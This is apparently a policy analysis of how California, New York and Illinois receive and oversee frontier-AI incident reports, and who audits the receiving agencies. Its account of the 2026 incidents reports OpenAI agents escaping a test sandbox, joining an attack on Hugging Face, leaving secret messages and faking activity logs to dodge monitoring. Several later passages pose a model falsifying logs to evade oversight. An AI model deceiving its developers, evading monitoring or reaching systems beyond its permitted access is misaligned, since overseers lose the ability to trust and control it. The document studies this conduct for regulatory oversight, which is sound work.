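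Standing, the right to bring a case, is easier to establish in California courts than in federal court. A person seeking a writ normally needs a personal stake in the outcome, but California courts make an exception for people seeking to enforce an important public duty. A safety nonprofit or an ordinary resident could probably use this exception to argue that Cal OES had ignored incident reports. An AI company would have a personal stake if Cal OES stored its reports carelessly, and it might be best placed to sue because it would know what it had sent and what harm a leak could do.

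Proof is harder to get, so a writ is most useful for stopping neglect that somebody has already discovered. A nonprofit cannot read the reports and has no list of them, so it would need a whistleblower, an audit or a successful records request to have much of a case. Cal OES could answer with a sworn statement that its staff had reviewed everything. The nonprofit could ask the court to let it question those staff or see the access log, but a judge with no specific reason to doubt the statement might accept it.

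A person injured by an AI model might try to sue the state for damages if Cal OES had ignored a warning about the model. California allows some lawsuits over an agency's failure to perform a mandatory duty, if the Legislature created the duty to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. The duty to review incident reports might qualify. The injured person would also have to show that reading the report would have prevented the harm, and Cal OES could reply that SB 53 allowed it to read the report and do nothing. The law generally protects agencies from liability for such discretionary choices.

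### Could lawsuits against companies expose the files?

Lawsuits against AI companies could reveal what Cal OES received, even though Cal OES would not be a defendant. Each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery in the OpenAI case could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened".

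OpenAI should have copies of everything it sent to Cal OES, and SB 53 does not bar courts from ordering a company to produce its own copies. Bonta could therefore get the risk summaries from OpenAI even if he had trouble getting them from Cal OES. He could then compare them with the company's internal test results, which Cal OES has no express power to do.

Private plaintiffs can use discovery as well. A public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 29 September (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). On 12 November, a coalition of advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development (LAist, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Private plaintiffs cannot collect SB 53's penalties, but they could request the reports as evidence for other claims if their cases reached discovery.

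A company could claim that a report contained trade secrets. California's trade-secret privilege does not apply if it would conceal a fraud or otherwise cause injustice, so the plaintiff would try to show that the report was necessary to prove the case. The judge could read the report privately to decide, then let the plaintiff's lawyers see it on the condition that they told nobody else. If the plaintiff demanded documents from Cal OES instead, the agency could claim the official-information privilege, which it might also use against a legislative subpoena. The judge could again read the documents privately.

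A report that became evidence in court would not automatically remain secret. California's court rules presume that court records are open. To seal one, a judge must find an overriding interest, such as protecting a trade secret or preventing an attack, that outweighs the public's right of access and would probably be harmed if the record stayed open. The judge must also seal no more than necessary. A judge would take SB 53's exemption from public records requests seriously, but the exemption does not by itself determine whether a court record is sealed. If two pages of a 30-page summary explained how to get around a company's monitoring, a judge could seal those two pages and leave the other 28 open.

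These rules mainly apply to documents the parties file to support their arguments. Most documents a company produces in discovery never reach the judge and can stay confidential under a protective order. Many cases also settle before trial, and Myrow cautions that a settlement could keep the public from learning what happened inside OpenAI.

Even a full trial might reveal little about Cal OES. A jury could learn that OpenAI had sent a vague summary in April but not whether anyone at the agency had read it, because the answer would not determine whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI might raise the question itself, since it could have a stronger interest than the state's lawyers in exposing the agency's neglect. If Bonta claimed that the company had hidden a danger, OpenAI's lawyers would have good reason to ask whether the state had received a description of that danger months earlier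 and ignored it.

### A court that could block dangerous AI

In an October 2026 letter, Anthropic proposed giving courts a role in blocking dangerous AI. Judges would then act more like the federal surveillance court, which decides whether to allow surveillance before it happens. Ordinary courts have usually become involved in AI safety only after a company's model has done damage.

A court order blocking a model would check the company that made it. Whether the order also checked Cal OES would depend on who could request it and what evidence the judge could demand. If only Cal OES could bring a case, it could ignore the reports it receives without ever coming before the court. If the Attorney General could also bring one, and the judge could demand the company's last four risk summaries and the agency's notes on them, the judge would quickly learn whether the agency had made any notes.

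## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about the arrangement?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were communicating, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible and called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Common Dreams.

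The attack was the first prominent test of SB 53's reporting rules. Cal OES concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

The attack fairly clearly falls outside three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident. Tampering with a model's weights and losing control of a model count only if someone dies or is physically injured, and there is no sign that anyone was. Harm from a catastrophic risk is a slightly closer fit, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the attack didn't come close to injuring more than 50 people, and nobody has reported $1 billion in damage. The act defines a catastrophic risk by the amount of harm it could cause, so a lawyer would have only a weak argument that the risk materialized as soon as the attack began, however small the damage.

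People also disagree about whether OpenAI lost control of its models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to that description because the models were doing a task OpenAI had given them, with access OpenAI had provided. At the Assembly's hearing on 10 August, OpenAI's John Lindsay said that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings, and that one factor is whether a model is pursuing its assigned objective. The question makes no difference under current law because there was no injury, but it would matter if California required companies to report every loss of control.

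Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the agents' behavior fits the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local's account of an investigation by METR. If OpenAI used those logs to monitor the agents, faking them looks like the kind of deception the act describes.

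SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. KQED and Mission Local took this to exclude what happened during OpenAI's test, but OpenAI designed that test to measure hacking, not to find out whether its models would falsify records, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply to the faked logs.

OpenAI would still have a good argument, because the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Lindsay told legislators that the test combined conditions, including an internal research prototype and reduced safeguards, that were not representative of how OpenAI normally runs its models. But hundreds of agents had attacked a real company while some of them hid what they were doing, which is at least some evidence that similar models could do much more damage. The act doesn't define how large an increase in risk is "material", so a judge could accept either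 argument.

Anthropic's incidents are easier to classify. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that an outside vendor had left an internet connection open by mistake, so the models had not broken out. If the models injured nobody and did not deceive Anthropic, the incidents fit none of the four definitions. Guru also said that one of the models was not a frontier model. If that model was also below SB 53's computing threshold, Anthropic would not have had to report its incident even if someone had been hurt.

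These gaps are partly deliberate. Late amendments limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Senator Wiener told Mission Local he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

### What is known about reports to Cal OES?

Jonathan Snow, Cal OES's deputy director for homeland security, said at the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That statement is true, but it doesn't explain why the agency thought the definition of deception didn't apply.

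Snow reached his conclusion while OpenAI was still investigating. At the same hearing, Lindsay said he could not yet say definitively how the attack should be classified legally, and offered to follow up with the committee. METR's findings came out about two weeks later. It is unclear whether Cal OES knew about the faked logs when Snow testified, or whether it reconsidered its position afterward. It may have relied on what OpenAI chose to disclose. No outside body appears to have reviewed the agency's conclusion.

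It would also be hard to tell whether a report was late. If the attack was reportable and OpenAI first connected it to its models on 21 July, the 15-day deadline was 5 August. But OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. It limited METR and Redwood Research, the other outside investigator, to events between 26 June and 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. So their work cannot establish when OpenAI knew enough to be required to report.

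No company appears to have announced that it sent Cal OES a report about any 2026 incident, and Cal OES does not appear to have confirmed receiving one or published a total. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack, according to KQED. Those authorities may or may not have included Cal OES. An ordinary Californian has little chance of finding out whether companies are complying with the law. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee oversees it, said in August, seven months after it took effect, that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

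OpenAI could have filed a report as a precaution, so Snow's statement doesn't prove that none arrived. Suppose OpenAI filed one on 4 August. Cal OES staff might have left it unopened, or read it that afternoon and quietly warned other companies about the same weakness. Either way, the public would have seen the same thing as if OpenAI had sent nothing.

Each possibility calls for a different response. If OpenAI sent nothing because the law didn't require a report, legislators should consider widening the definitions. If staff ignored a report, wider definitions would bring in more reports without getting staff to act on them. If staff read it and warned the right people, the system worked, and the state needs a way to show that without publishing the details.

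Mission Local reported that Reuters linked OpenAI in September to a May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident promptly, and it is also unclear whether Cal OES knew about it before the journalists did.

It is also unclear what Cal OES had learned from OpenAI's internal-use risk summaries. If OpenAI filed quarterly, the agency should have had at least one summary before the attack. That summary might have included a warning that a model could escape during a test, or it might have been too vague to be useful. An auditor with access to it could quickly check.

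The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which runs the reporting portal, also works with the companies. On the day of the hearing, the Governor of California (2026) announced a program that will use AI to help the state and its partners defend against cyberattacks, and the center will run it. Lindsay welcomed the program and said OpenAI had offered several states, including California, up to $1 million in free use of its models for cybersecurity testing. Guru said the state's security operations center had already found 40 vulnerabilities with Anthropic's models.

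This cooperation could make Californians safer. But it also gives the center a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose confidential reports it receives, and staff who want a company's help may be reluctant to challenge that company over a borderline filing. Nothing suggests that this affected Snow's conclusion, but an outside reviewer would still want to ask about it.

Legislators have so far relied on informal contact. Assemblymember Jeff Gonzalez complained at the hearing that legislators were learning about incidents only afterward, according to the CalMatters transcript. Jacqui Irwin, who was chairing, suggested that members invite Cal OES to their offices for briefings. This is sensible, but members can't ask about reports they don't know exist.

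### What did the governor's report recommend?

Newsom's order of 18 September gave Cal OES and the Government Operations Agency, which oversees several state administrative departments, until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. CalMatters reported that he asked for ways to place outside safety evaluators in AI companies, verify the companies' safety frameworks independently, and shut down dangerous models. He also wanted companies to report a wider range of incidents.

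The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts. Newsom released it on 18 November. Consulting Cal OES made sense because its staff know the practical problems with the current system. But agencies rarely volunteer for more oversight of their own work, and CalMatters described Newsom's request as being about oversight of the companies.

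The recommendations would shorten the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. This could help a lot if a model were still attacking other systems, but much less if Cal OES took weeks to open the report. A company that discovered an incident on a Friday evening would have to report it by Sunday evening, and somebody would need to be on duty to read it. Cal OES already runs a warning center around the clock for other emergencies, so it could probably arrange this, but the staff would have to recognize which AI reports were urgent.

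Wider definitions would also increase the number of reports. If the state required a report for every loss of control and six large developers each had more than 80, as OpenAI did, Cal OES would receive more than 480 reports. Many would probably be trivial, and a two-person team could easily miss a serious one.

In August, OpenAI proposed a narrower change, asking California to require monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would cover the Hugging Face attack. It probably would not cover an incident KQED described, in which another OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. That escape harmed nobody else, but a safety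 agency would want that sort of early warning.

The best-known recommendation would let the state order a company to stop running a model. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites Anadolu Agency. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. Cal OES would then investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

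The state would also set safety standards for AI companies and license independent verification organizations to test whether the companies met them. These organizations would have access to the models and give state regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke an organization's license if it lacked independence or expertise. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the state might also assign evaluators to companies, so that companies could not choose their own.

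*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) attributes most of these powers to "the state" without specifying who would use them.

| Recommended power | Who would hold it | Check on how the state uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Receive more incident reports, within 48 hours | Presumably Cal OES, which receives them now | Unclear |
| Order an emergency shutdown | State officials; the agency is unclear | A court could suspend the order, and Cal OES would investigate afterward |
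| License verification organizations and revoke licenses | The state; the agency is unclear | Unclear |
| Cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI | The state; the agency is unclear | Unclear |

If Cal OES issued the shutdown orders, it would be investigating its own decisions. If the Government Operations Agency issued them, Cal OES would be investigating another agency's decisions, but both agencies would still answer to the governor. Either agency could draw useful technical lessons from an investigation, but it would be less likely to conclude that the governor's office had waited too long.

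Another recommendation could help outsiders indirectly by extending SB 53's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, who might know what a company had told the state and would risk less by speaking up. They still wouldn't know what Cal OES had done with the information.

### Who would the new auditors audit?

California has passed two laws to support independent testing of AI. Senate Bill 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent verification organizations that assess the safety of AI models and systems. Assembly Bill 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check whether models and systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence and integrity. Newsom signed both in 2026, and in September he ordered agencies to carry them out faster.

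Both laws concern people who examine AI companies' products, and neither appears to let those people examine Cal OES. A registered auditor could test whether OpenAI's model hides its actions from its developer, but would have no right to see whether a state employee had read OpenAI's description of the problem. CalMatters notes that the laws also don't require companies to hire these auditors. The November recommendations would require independent testing, but only of the companies.

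Verification organizations could nevertheless provide a small check on the agency. Suppose one sends the agency an unredacted finding that a model can disable its developer's monitoring. The organization would keep a copy and know when it sent the finding. If the agency asked no questions for three months, the organization's staff would have good reason to suspect that nobody had read it.

But they might not say so, because the findings would probably be confidential and the organization would need the state's license to stay in business. If the state also assigned its work, the organization would depend less on the companies and more on the state. That would be better for testing models honestly, but it would discourage complaints about the officials who assign the work.

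The field is also small, and people move between employers. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, one has since joined Cal OES, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. Many of the experts best able to judge how Cal OES reads a risk summary may therefore have worked with the people who wrote or read it. These moves are not improper, and the state needs people who understand the technology.

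### Should California settle oversight first?

The November recommendations could give the state much more power over AI before anyone decides who will oversee how it uses that power. Cal OES currently receives documents. An agency that could also stop a company's model could do more good, but its mistakes would be more serious. An order based on a misread report could disable software that hospitals rely on, and a governor could threaten a shutdown to punish a company for criticizing him.

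Supporters of a shutdown power can reply that an emergency leaves no time for a hearing. Health inspectors can close a dangerous restaurant before the owner is heard, because customers could get sick in the meantime. A model that is breaking into other organizations' computers can do harm much faster than a dirty kitchen, and a court can review the order the next day. The recommended limits on shutdown orders follow this reasoning and seem like reasonable protection against an overly aggressive state.

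They offer much less protection against a state that fails to act. A company that receives a shutdown order has a strong reason to go to court. If officials ignore a warning or never read it, the company has no reason to complain, and nobody else knows there was a decision to challenge. Cal OES's investigation would also happen only after an order. The known problem in 2026 was that the state learned little about what the companies' models were doing, so failing to act seems at least as likely as acting too quickly.

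The need for speed is therefore a good reason to let officials issue an order before a judge approves it, but not to put off deciding who will review their work. An official could take a few minutes to record when a warning arrived and what the agency decided, and a later audit of those records wouldn't delay anything. Legislators can create the shutdown power and its oversight in the same bill. If they had to choose between a shutdown power without oversight and no power at all, the first might still be better for a while, because courts could correct the worst abuses.

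On 23 November, Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Legislators return on 7 December, which would leave them just over two weeks. In a regular session, the state constitution bars them from acting on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-quarters of each house votes to waive the wait. The governor could also call a special session, where the rule does not apply. It is unclear whether the draft says who would audit the agencies that gain new powers. When legislators last rewrote these rules in a hurry, in September 2025, they gave nobody a clear duty to read the internal-use summaries.

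If the bill doesn't pass in December, it will fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027. He has also promised quick legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), and said he would work with the Legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". His administration will also inherit whatever companies have sent to Cal OES and will probably write the first annual report on the incidents of 2026. Unless the same people are still in charge of reading companies' reports, it may find it easier than Newsom's administration would have to admit that some went unread.

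## Are New York and Illinois better equipped?

Unlike California, New York and Illinois each have an inspector general with authority over the agency that will receive AI reports, and an auditor who can examine that agency without waiting for legislators to approve a request. But neither state's AI law requires any of these officials to check whether the agency reads its reports. None of them has overseen this reporting yet, because both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

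Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* counts Illinois as the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law. All three laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words. The Hugging Face attack would therefore have raised the same doubts in New York or Illinois as in California. The laws differ more in which agency receives the reports and what it may do with them.

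### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. She thought the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act close to SB 53.

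New York's original bill would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. The amended act sends them to a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. Like California, New York made a late change that moved the reports away from the official who can sue the companies. DFS employees are used to reading companies' confidential files, although a bank examiner may know little about AI. DIGIT answers to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints.

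Under the final text of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026), a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. *New York's RAISE Act Signals a Push Toward State-Level AI Safety Standards* notes that California allows 15 days. Both states have a 24-hour rule for imminent dangers.

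Large frontier developers must also send DIGIT summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months. DFS wants each one within 30 days of the end of the quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so the summaries for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by the end of April. A company can propose another schedule, but DIGIT must agree to it, whereas in California the company only has to notify Cal OES of the new schedule.

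New York's act fixes one of SB 53's omissions. DIGIT may send the internal-use summaries, as well as incident reports, to other government bodies, and it must consider sending both to the Attorney General. But like SB 53, the act doesn't expressly require anyone to read the summaries.

DIGIT must take "all reasonable precautions" to limit access to internal-use reports to personnel authorized to know the information. The act also exempts incident reports and internal-use reports from New York's Freedom of Information Law, but the exemption contains an apparent drafting mistake. It covers internal-use reports under section 1421, whereas companies submit their summaries under section 1422. A journalist could therefore argue that the summaries are open to the public. A judge would probably recognize what lawmakers meant, and DFS could also use older exemptions for trade secrets and public safety.

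DIGIT has more power over the companies than Cal OES does. It can make rules, including ones that require additional reports, and fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a basic disclosure statement. It must publish a list of the large developers that have filed these statements. The list will help outsiders work out how many summaries DIGIT should receive.

Large developers will also pay DIGIT's operating costs. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the dedicated, fee-funded office as an important addition to California's approach. The state budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. That is about 17 times the $618,000 a year proposed for Cal OES, but the New York figure includes computer systems and comes from a Ukrainian financial news site, which is a weak source for it.

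Despite its funding, DIGIT does not yet have a large staff. In September, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* adds that other DFS employees were already working on the law and that more full-time staff would join over the following weeks and months.

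From 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report goes to the governor and eight legislators, four of them from the minority party in their house, so the governor's opponents get a copy without having to ask for one. Like California's report, it does not have to include how long the agency took to read what it received.

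### Who can check DIGIT?

New York's State Inspector General can examine and copy any record of the agencies the office covers, even if another law makes the record confidential. The office covers executive agencies whose heads the governor appoints, which appears to include DFS. The RAISE Act's secrecy rules should therefore not stop an investigation.

The Inspector General can investigate less than this access suggests. Section 53 of the New York Executive Law directs the office to investigate corruption, fraud, criminal activity, conflicts of interest and abuse. The Inspector General could investigate a DIGIT employee who left a report unread because he was negotiating for a job at the company that sent it, since that is a conflict of interest. But if the employee left it unread because he had too much work, the Inspector General would have to call this "abuse", which is a stretch.

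New York's Inspector General mostly investigates misconduct, while federal inspectors general also review programs. A misconduct investigator checks whether a particular person broke the rules. A program reviewer might also find that an office took five months to read an urgent warning even though everyone followed the rules. The governor appoints the Inspector General, whose term ends with the governor's, so the office is not well placed to embarrass the governor's new AI agency.

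New York's elected State Comptroller audits state agencies' performance as well as their spending. The Comptroller chooses what to audit, so DIGIT could be audited without the committee vote that is usually needed in California. After an audit, the agency's head has 180 days to report to the governor, the Comptroller and legislative leaders on how the agency has responded to the recommendations.

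The Comptroller's right to read the AI reports is less certain. California law opens confidential records to the State Auditor unless another law specifically forbids it, and New York does not appear to have an equivalent. The RAISE Act does not mention the Comptroller. But the Comptroller's auditing power comes from the state constitution, and the office already audits Medicaid claims, which contain private medical information. DIGIT could also give auditors the reports voluntarily, because the act lets it share them with other government bodies. If DIGIT refused, the Comptroller could still audit its procedures and ask for a list of dates.

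Legislative committees have no automatic right to the files, but DIGIT may share both kinds of document with them, and the committees can also issue subpoenas. A New York committee could probably discuss a report in private, because the state's Open Meetings Law allows closed sessions on matters whose disclosure would endanger public safety. California's constitution has no such exception for committees.

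On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Like her counterpart in California, she can seek penalties only from companies. The penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### Illinois SB 315

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The law requires AI reports to go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS). The agency resembles Cal OES but also handles nuclear safety, so it has some experience with dangerous technology.

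The most useful difference from California is that incident reports in Illinois go to two offices. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to both IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it occurred. Both offices must review the report. If IEMA-OHS ignored a report, the Attorney General would already have a copy.

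The Attorney General also helps prepare the annual report on incidents, and so might notice before publication if an incident is missing from IEMA-OHS's total. But the Attorney General represents state agencies in court, as in California, and might prefer to correct the total quietly. The first report is also not due until 1 January 2029, two years after the law takes effect.

Internal-use summaries go only to IEMA-OHS, every three months or on another schedule that it accepts. Illinois followed California closely here. Both states have the same need-to-know rule, and neither expressly requires the agency that receives the summaries to read them or authorizes it to pass them on.

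Illinois encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold. The state could then receive reports of cases like one of Anthropic's in 2026. The law also protects safety employees who take their concerns directly to IEMA-OHS, while SB 53 does not protect employees who go to Cal OES.

IEMA-OHS charges large developers for the cost of administering the law and must publish a list of those that have filed disclosure statements. Illinois has its own drafting mistake in its secrecy rules. The law exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but Section 20 covers whistleblowers.

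### Who sees the results of the Illinois audits?

From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. For companies that become large developers after that date, the duty starts 90 days after they qualify. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the audit requirement as the first of its kind in the United States.

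The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company. The company may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of the company's published safety documents and other material reasonably needed for the audit. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying or notes. The final report must describe any significant failures to comply and assess the company's internal controls.

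The state sees much less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General. Either office can ask for access to the report, but the company can still redact it to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. In most cases, officials will see the same redacted copy as the public. A watchdog searching IEMA-OHS's files would also find only that copy, unless the state had obtained the full report another way, such as through a lawsuit.

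These auditors examine the companies, but they could also help outsiders check IEMA-OHS. The audit covers the section of the law that requires internal-use summaries, so an auditor should check whether the company sent them. If an auditor reported that a company filed all four of its summaries in 2028, and IEMA-OHS could find only three, the agency would have to explain what happened to the fourth. But the auditor could not tell whether anyone had read the other three.

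The audit does not cover the section on incident reporting. An auditor may examine how a company's framework handles incidents, but does not have to confirm that the company reported each one to the state.

### Who can check IEMA-OHS?

Illinois has a separate Executive Inspector General for each of five statewide elected officials. One covers the Attorney General's office, and another covers the governor's agencies, including IEMA-OHS. The governor appoints that second inspector general to a five-year term with the Senate's approval and can remove them only for cause.

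The State Officials and Employees Ethics Act lets these inspectors general investigate fraud and other misconduct, as well as mismanagement and nonfeasance, which means failing to do something the law requires. This list fits an unread report much better than New York's does. An IEMA-OHS employee's failure to open an incident report would probably be nonfeasance. Ignoring the quarterly summaries would be harder to classify, since no one has to read them, but it could count as mismanagement.

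Inspectors general in Illinois can issue subpoenas, and state employees must cooperate with them or risk dismissal. But their investigations usually start with an allegation about someone's conduct, not a plan to review a whole program. The state's ethics commission must publish the report of any investigation that leads to a dismissal or a suspension of at least three days, but it can choose whether to publish others. A report that blames poor management in general might lead to no punishment and never be published.

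The Illinois Auditor General is the strongest watchdog in any of the three states for this purpose. The legislature appoints the Auditor General for ten years by a three-fifths vote in each house. State law requires the office to examine every state agency at least once every two years, so an examination of IEMA-OHS doesn't require suspicion of neglect or a committee's approval. The examinations include cybersecurity and whether the agency has obeyed the law.

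The Auditor General has broad access to agencies' records, and SB 315 does not exclude the office. IEMA-OHS could object that auditors have no specific need to know a summary's contents, but that would be a weak reason to withhold the record of when its staff opened the file.

A routine examination could still miss the AI program. IEMA-OHS distributes a lot of disaster money, and auditors with limited time might reasonably test grants instead of a few dozen AI reports. They might also confirm that the agency had set up a reporting system without checking what staff did with the reports. Either house of the legislature can pass a resolution ordering a performance audit, which could look more closely.

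Illinois legislators could discuss the results in private. The state constitution lets a house close a committee meeting, but only if two-thirds of the members elected to that house decide that the public interest requires it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cal OES | DIGIT, part of DFS | IEMA-OHS; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| Inspector general | None with general authority over Cal OES | Covers corruption, fraud, crime, conflicts of interest and abuse | Covers misconduct, mismanagement and failure to perform duties |
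| Auditor | State Auditor, usually after a committee approves a request | Elected Comptroller, who chooses what to audit; access to the reports is less certain | Auditor General, who must examine each agency at least every two years |
| Attorney General's role | Seeks penalties from companies; depends on Cal OES for reports | Seeks penalties from companies; DIGIT must consider sharing reports and summaries | Seeks penalties from companies; receives and must review incident reports |
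| Legislative access | Cal OES may share incident reports; closed hearings are mostly unavailable | DIGIT may share incident reports and summaries; closed sessions are probably available | Officials may share incident reports; a two-thirds vote can close a hearing |
| Public report | Annual, from 2027 | Annual, from 2028 | Annual, from January 2029; companies also publish redacted audits |

### One incident in three states

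Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, a company discovers that a model it uses internally has been falsifying its activity logs to avoid monitoring. Nobody is hurt, but the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, so it counts as a critical safety incident in all three states. The company sends out four copies of the same report.

| Who holds the copy | Deadline | Which watchdogs could see it |
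|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | 16 March, unless California has shortened its deadline | The State Auditor, once an audit begins |
| DIGIT | 9 a.m. on 4 March | The State Inspector General, in a misconduct case; probably the Comptroller, in an audit |
| IEMA-OHS | 9 a.m. on 4 March | The Executive Inspector General for the governor's agencies, in an investigation; the Auditor General, in a regular examination |
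| Illinois Attorney General | 9 a.m. on 4 March | The Executive Inspector General for the Attorney General, in an investigation; the Auditor General, in a regular examination |

A legislative committee in each state could also ask for the report or try to subpoena it. The attorneys general of California and New York would see the report if the receiving agency shared it or if they demanded it from the company during an investigation.

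Suppose all four offices leave the report unopened until August because their staff are busy. In Illinois, an employee who noticed the delay could complain to an inspector general with clear authority to investigate. In New York, the employee would do better to contact the Comptroller, because the Inspector General is a poor fit for cases of simple neglect. In California, the employee could go to the State Auditor. If no employee complained, Illinois would be the only state where an audit still had to happen. Its next regular audit might find the delay, but the auditors might not look at this report.

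Probably none of these watchdogs would act by Friday, 5 March, when a warning to other companies might do the most good, but they could later find out why the warning was late.

### Does filing in three states help?

Sending the same report to several offices makes it less likely that all of them will overlook it. If each of the four offices had a 20 percent chance of missing the report, and their mistakes were unrelated, all four would miss it only 1 time in 625. In practice, their mistakes would often be related. A vague report could fail to alarm anyone, and officials in Illinois might assume that California was dealing with a California company.

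More copies also create more opportunities for a leak. As a hypothetical example, if each of the four offices had a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, and the breaches were unrelated, the chance of at least one would be nearly 8 percent. Whether another copy is worth the added risk depends on what it contains. A short incident report may prevent harm if a second reader sees it, and much of it may soon be out of date. A detailed summary of how a company's models could evade control is more useful to an attacker. Six companies filing quarterly in three states would produce 72 copies of such summaries a year, and no law in any of those states expressly requires anyone to read them.

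The three states ask for nearly the same facts about an incident, so a company can mostly reuse its report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and says they have created a national standard in practice. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argued in January that overlapping state duties produce "more friction, not more coherence", but that objection has less force now that New York's amendments are law. Companies still have to track different deadlines and pay fees in two states.

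Duplicate reports are a cross-check only if someone compares them. Within Illinois, the Attorney General can compare incident reports with IEMA-OHS. No law requires the three states to compare theirs, and doing so from their annual reports won't be easy, because those start in different years and omit the companies' names. Different totals also would not prove that an agency had lost a report, because an incident reported in California might not have involved a model developed, deployed or operating in New York.

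New York has the clearest power to start a comparison, because DIGIT may send reports to "other governmental entities" and the act does not limit these to New York agencies. California and Illinois let their officials send incident reports to appropriate state agencies, which probably means their own. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This is practical because DIGIT is part of a financial regulator.

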